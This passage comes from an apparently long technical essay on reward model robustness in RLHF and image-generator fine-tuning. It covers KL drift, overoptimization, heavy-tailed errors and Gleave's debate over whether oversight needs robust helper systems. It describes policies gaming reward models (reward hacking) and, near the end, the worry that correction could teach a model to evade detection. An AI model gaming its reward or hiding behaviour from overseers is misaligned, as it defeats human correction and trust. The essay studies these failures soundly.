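| Placing, ReCouPLe | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

For picking up, ReCouPLe did better with 200 comparisons than the method without reasons did with 2,000. The method in the middle rows for each task received the same reasons but didn't divide the description in two, and it gained little from them. The benefit therefore depends partly on how the reward model uses the reasons. ReCouPLe still scored 78.3% on picking up when only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons came with reasons.

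The researchers wrote the reasons themselves, though, and in this test they gave the same reason for every comparison, that the cube was larger. That reason directly identifies the feature that matters. Annotators of chatbot answers would give many different reasons, and some would be wrong. An annotator impressed by an answer's length might sincerely write that it was "more thorough", and the model would then learn from that reason to reward length.

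### What the lower bounds hold fixed

None of these results contradicts the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which bounds the number of labeled examples needed by a learner that starts with no information about the means and gets no other data. Each method changes one of those conditions. Pretraining narrows the range of possible answers before the first comparison. AI labels add examples that cost far less than human ones. A tie or a written reason can show that a feature should have no weight, so the learner has one fewer of the $d$ weights to estimate. Reweighting uses a benchmark's labels to decide how much each existing example should count.

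Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim, but it is harder to refute the narrower claim that comparisons can't reveal a bias all their labels share, so correcting one takes outside knowledge of what should affect a preference. Selecting ties, reweighting and using written reasons all relied on someone to supply that knowledge. The method of Yang and colleagues didn't use it, so it can't detect a biased label. Supplying the knowledge is easy for emojis and fairly easy for Markdown. But if annotators, AI judges and researchers all mistake a confident tone for competence, nobody will think to build tied pairs that vary in tone, and the reward model will learn the mistake from every source.

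## From small perturbations to a policy that optimises the score

In the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues and of Tsipras and colleagues, the adversary makes small changes to an existing input without changing the right answer. A policy, by contrast, can write any response that scores well, whether it is better than before, worse, or about something else. Its main constraint is usually the KL penalty on drift from the starting model.

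Drift depends on how likely the starting model was to give a response, not on how many words change. If the starting model gives a certain response with probability $p$, a policy that always gives that response has drifted by $\log(1/p)$. This drift is 0.7 when $p$ is one half and 13.8 when it is one in a million. An odd synonym that an attack finds after thousands of tries can therefore be a tiny edit but require a lot of drift from a policy that uses it routinely. Ending every answer with a compliment may require little drift, because the starting model already does it now and then. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behavior a lot with little drift, while other drift raises neither the score nor true quality.

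The adversary and the policy face different limits, so a reward model can fail against one and withstand the other. A linear example shows both cases.

### How a linear policy spends its drift

Suppose a response is a list of features that are normally distributed under the starting model, with covariance matrix $S$. The reward model scores it as $w^\top x$, and its true quality is $v^\top x$. The ideal policy again weights each response by $e^{r/\tau}$, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves is the only optimum when the set of responses is finite. For normal features, this leaves the covariance unchanged and moves the mean:

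$$\text{mean shift}=\frac{Sw}{\tau},\qquad \text{drift}=\frac{w^\top Sw}{2\tau^2},\qquad \text{gain in score}=\frac{w^\top Sw}{\tau},\qquad \text{gain in quality}=\frac{v^\top Sw}{\tau}.$$

If the features are independent, each one's share of the drift equals its share of the score variance among the starting model's responses. That share depends on the square of the feature's weight.

Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 to one robust feature and 0.02 to each of 10,000 brittle features. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and quality depends only on the robust one. The squared brittle weights add up to 4, so the brittle features account for 80% of the drift. At $\tau=1$, the policy moves the robust feature by one standard deviation and each brittle feature by 0.02 standard deviations, which raises the score by 5 and quality by 1. With the same drift, a reward model without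 the brittle weights would have raised quality by 2.24. In this example, brittle features account for more than half of the drift once there are more than 2,500 of them.

#### Waste and harm

The brittle features in this example waste drift without making the responses worse. Writing $K$ for the drift, $s_q$ for the standard deviation of quality among the starting model's responses, and $\rho$ for the correlation between score and quality there,

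$$\text{gain in quality}=\rho\, s_q\sqrt{2K}.$$

Irrelevant brittle features lower $\rho$ (here from 1 to 0.45) but can't make it negative, so quality keeps rising however far the policy drifts.

Under the definition used in *GARDO* (2025), reward hacking occurs only when a policy that is optimal for the proxy reward has a lower true reward than the starting policy. In the linear case this happens only if $\rho$ is negative. Suppose each brittle feature lowers quality by $c$ per unit. The gain in quality becomes $(1-200c)/\tau$, which is negative once $c$ exceeds 0.005, a quarter of the weight the reward model gives the feature. But the reward model would then misrank more than half of the pairs written by the starting model, and a developer could discover this before training the policy.

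Harm is harder to foresee when a feature does no damage in ordinary amounts but a lot in excess. Let $b$ be the brittle features' total contribution to the score, which has a standard deviation of 2 at the start, and suppose they lower quality by $0.02b^2$. Among the starting model's responses, this loss hardly matters, and the reward model ranks about 65% of pairs correctly with or without it. The policy's results are very different:

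| Penalty strength $\tau$ | Drift | Gain in score | Gain in quality, excess harmless | Gain in quality, excess harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.64 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.32 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 3.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 62.5 | 25.0 | 5.00 | −3.00 |

In the last column, quality peaks, falls back to its starting level and keeps falling, while the score continues to climb. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a similar rise and fall in experiments where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment.

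#### Brittle but useful, sturdy but wasteful

The adversary's effect grows with the sum of the absolute weights, as before, but the drift depends on the sum of the squared weights. With many tiny weights, the first sum can be much larger than the second.

A reward model with poor robust accuracy can still produce a good policy. If the brittle weights in the example are cut from 0.02 to 0.002, their absolute values still add up to 20, but their squares add up to only 0.04. The reward model then ranks 94% of pairs correctly. If an adversary can shift each brittle feature of one response by a tenth of a standard deviation, only about one pair in six keeps its correct ranking. Yet a policy trained on this reward model gains 98% as much quality as it would with a perfect reward, and only 4% of its drift is on brittle features.

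The reverse case replaces all 10,000 brittle features with one spurious feature, length, which has a weight of 2. Small edits barely change a response's length, so the reward model is much harder to attack. But length now accounts for 80% of the drift, and every number in the table stays the same. A policy can write longer answers, which an adversary limited to small edits cannot do.

Making a reward model robust to small edits removes only some of the errors that a policy can exploit. The policies that Tamber and colleagues trained on robust reward models had only a modest advantage, which is consistent with this.

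### Low average error and rare responses

In the linear case, training on the reward model instead of the true reward lowers the policy's net score (true reward minus the drift penalty) by the variance of the scoring error divided by $2\tau$. A reward model that is nearly right about ordinary responses therefore gives a nearly ideal policy, unless the penalty is very weak.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. It also proves that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions where optimising the learned reward can still produce a bad policy. The paper shows that similar problems remain with the kind of regularisation RLHF uses.

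Suppose, for example, that all responses deserve the same score, but the reward model overrates one harmful response by 5 points, and the starting model gives that response one time in a million. The average error is 0.000005 points, and a test on 10,000 responses would almost certainly miss it. The ideal policy gives the harmful response 0.015% of the time with $\tau=1$, 2% with $\tau=0.5$, and 95% with $\tau=0.3$. This happens because average error weights each mistake by how often the starting model gives that response, while the policy multiplies that frequency by an exponential of the mistake's size.

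The penalty can fail altogether if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls slowly as their size grows. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than $x$ points with probability $1/x^2$. A policy can move 1% of its outputs to responses overrated by more than 10,000 points. This adds at least 100 points to its average score but only about 0.13 to its drift. The policy could reach an enormous score this way with hardly any improvement in quality. With normally distributed errors, the drift needed to reach responses with larger errors grows with the square of the error, while the score grows only in proportion to it, so the penalty works. A bounded reward also prevents the problem.

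One remedy is to give low scores to responses about which the comparisons contain little information. Zhu and colleagues (2023), whose error bound appeared earlier, showed that a policy trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward can fail where a policy trained on this pessimistic reward succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the responses that matter.

### How much drift the comparisons can support

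Scarce data also limits how much optimization is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

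$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of that many normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ standard deviations above average. Once the drift reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, further drift adds no guaranteed benefit and risks exploiting errors.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on them. The best true reward that selection could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. The same pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse. For the smallest reward model, growth in line with $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

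They chose the amount of optimization by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do. Their theory also assumes that each response's reward is independent of the others, so comparisons can't reveal general features of good responses. A reward model that learns such features might do better. Still, the result differs from premise 3 on the effect of scarce comparisons. Having fewer comparisons lowers the ceiling on what optimization can achieve, but only slowly, and there is no minimum number below which optimization must do harm.

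### Following a reward's gradient

Brittle features can enter a policy most directly when the policy is an image generator. The image and the reward are both continuous, so a developer can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score, then pass that gradient back through the generator to its parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on the digit classifier used the same kind of gradient, but here it has to change the generator in ways that raise the score across many images.

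A language model chooses discrete words, which blocks the gradient, so in RLHF the policy usually learns only from the scores of responses it has sampled. In the first linear example, the gradient would give all 10,001 weights from a single response. With scores alone, the estimated effect of the robust feature exceeds its sampling noise after about six responses, while the estimated effect of any one brittle feature does so after about 12,500. Sampling therefore favors the robust feature early on, but a long training run can score far more than 12,500 responses.

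*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes one of the main gradient methods. When the researchers used it to raise an aesthetic rating model's scores for pictures of animals, the pictures first improved and then became nearly identical. In another test, they rewarded the generator when a classifier classified its pictures as cats, although the prompt asked for a mouse. The pictures kept the shape of a mouse but took on the texture of a cat, which suggests that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape.

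Loss of variety is not by itself evidence of a brittle reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that collapse onto a few images is unavoidable when a developer maximizes expected reward without restriction. Even a perfect reward would cause this collapse if some image scored higher than all the others. *DiT-Air* (2025) provides direct evidence of misjudged quality. It reports that a human preference model sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so the developers stopped training early.

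#### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat this kind of reward hacking as an adversarial attack. They consider training a robust reward model impractical, partly because of the labeled data it would need, so they leave the reward model unchanged and replace each image's score with approximately the lowest score in a small neighborhood around that image. They make a similar change for small shifts in the generator's parameters.

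With one training method, this raised the score used in training from 24.9 to 32.0 and a separate preference score from 0.03 to 0.53. Less exploitation alone would probably not have raised the training score so much, so some of the gain must come from better optimization. Kim and Sim also found that scores from two other preference models fell as the reward became sharper around the generated images, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. But they measured both sharpness and scores over the course of training, so a common trend could explain part of the relationship. Their human evaluation had only 17 participants.

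Flattening also can't help with every brittle feature, because it works only where the reward is nonlinear. For a linear reward, the lowest score in a neighborhood is the original score minus a constant, so the gradient stays the same and the policy learns the same thing. But flattening is another case in which developers got more from a reward model without collecting more comparisons, contrary to premise 4.

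#### Sampling does not prevent exploitation

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with reinforcement learning, which does not need the reward model's gradients. The generator still produced duplicated limbs and merged objects under every reward they tried. This suggests that gradients are not the main problem, although the paper cites the hypothesis that methods with access to them are more prone to exploitation.

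The rewards barely penalized such faults. On 202 pairs of images, one with visible faults and one without, a leading human preference model scored the better image higher in only 108. A generator can exploit this large weakness without any subtle perturbation. Some of the training on that preference model was wasted, but it still improved the generator on a separate benchmark, where realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45 and consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30.

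### Does oversight need robust reward models?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI argued that this vulnerability threatens most plans for aligning advanced AI. These plans use helper systems to train or check a main system. In RLHF the helper is the reward model, and training directly rewards the main system for finding the helper's mistakes. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and low to medium for imitating human demonstrations, which doesn't reward the main system for finding such mistakes.

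Making systems more capable might not solve the problem by itself. Gleave's group trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games. The training took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The essay also cites Tsipras and colleagues' theorem to suggest that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable. That inference is weaker for reward models, since most experiments on them have found that robust training causes little loss of accuracy.

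#### Fresh feedback

A critic replied that RLHF only needs a reward model that accurately scores what the current policy writes, not one that withstands every attack. If developers keep collecting comparisons during training, annotators will see any exploit the policy has found and rate it lower, and the next reward model will correct the error. On this view, poor robustness just means that RLHF needs more human feedback, and larger models seem to need less of it.

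The example with harmful excess shows how well this can work. When the policy has lost all its gains, at $\tau=0.32$, the excess accounts for about half of the variation in quality among its responses. The reward model ranks only 40% of this policy's pairs correctly, compared with 65% of the starting model's. New comparisons would therefore reveal the problem quickly, although the original ones contained almost no sign of it.

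Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF, where the worst outcome might be a policy that moves from one exploit to the next and is useless but probably not dangerous. But he thought the extra feedback needed might grow exponentially instead of linearly. Deliberate adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable, and he saw no reason to expect the accidental kind in RLHF to do better. He also worried that rewarding bad behavior even temporarily could strengthen whatever part of the model produces it, and that later correction might train that part to avoid detection.

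Later experiments partly support both positions. Once someone has identified an exploit, repairing it can take very little data. Bukharin and colleagues needed few new pairs to defeat their own attacker. Hong and colleagues built an additional reward from roughly 200 example images, and it scored the fault-free image higher in 161 of 202 pairs. Adding it to the human preference reward raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58, although the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. But repairing known errors doesn't remove the rest, since the attacks of Tamber and colleagues still succeeded most of the time after adversarial training.

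Hanneke and Shaeiri's bounds assume that training examples come from a fixed distribution. A policy that keeps changing its responses violates that assumption, so the bounds don't settle the question of exponential growth.

#### The drift penalty

The critic also argued that the KL penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can judge reliably. Gleave agreed that this helps, and said that if the penalty alone were enough, RLHF might not need robust reward models. But he worried that a penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation could also keep a policy from learning anything far beyond its starting model.

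The linear formula supports that concern. Changing $\tau$ affects how far the policy moves along $Sw$ but not the direction, so a stronger penalty reduces the good and bad changes together. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in image generators. A KL penalty slowed reward growth, but runs with and without it showed similar exploitation at similar scores.

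Some developers replace the penalty's reference model with the latest policy after each round of training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that the effect of the reward then accumulates. In the linear case, ten rounds at $\tau=1$ shift the features as far as one round at $\tau=0.1$, and the drift from the original model is 100 times that of one round at $\tau=1$.

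The critic also mentioned DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that exploitation would persist in a less visible form, because DPO derives from the same objective. He appears to have been right, since Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and others that found the same rise and fall in quality for methods of this type.

The most serious disagreement is about outputs that people can't judge. Fresh feedback corrects an exploit only if annotators recognize it. Anyone can see a duplicated limb, but if a policy writes a long proof with a subtle error, annotators may prefer it for the same reason the reward model scores it highly. Each new round of comparisons will then reinforce the reward model's mistake.
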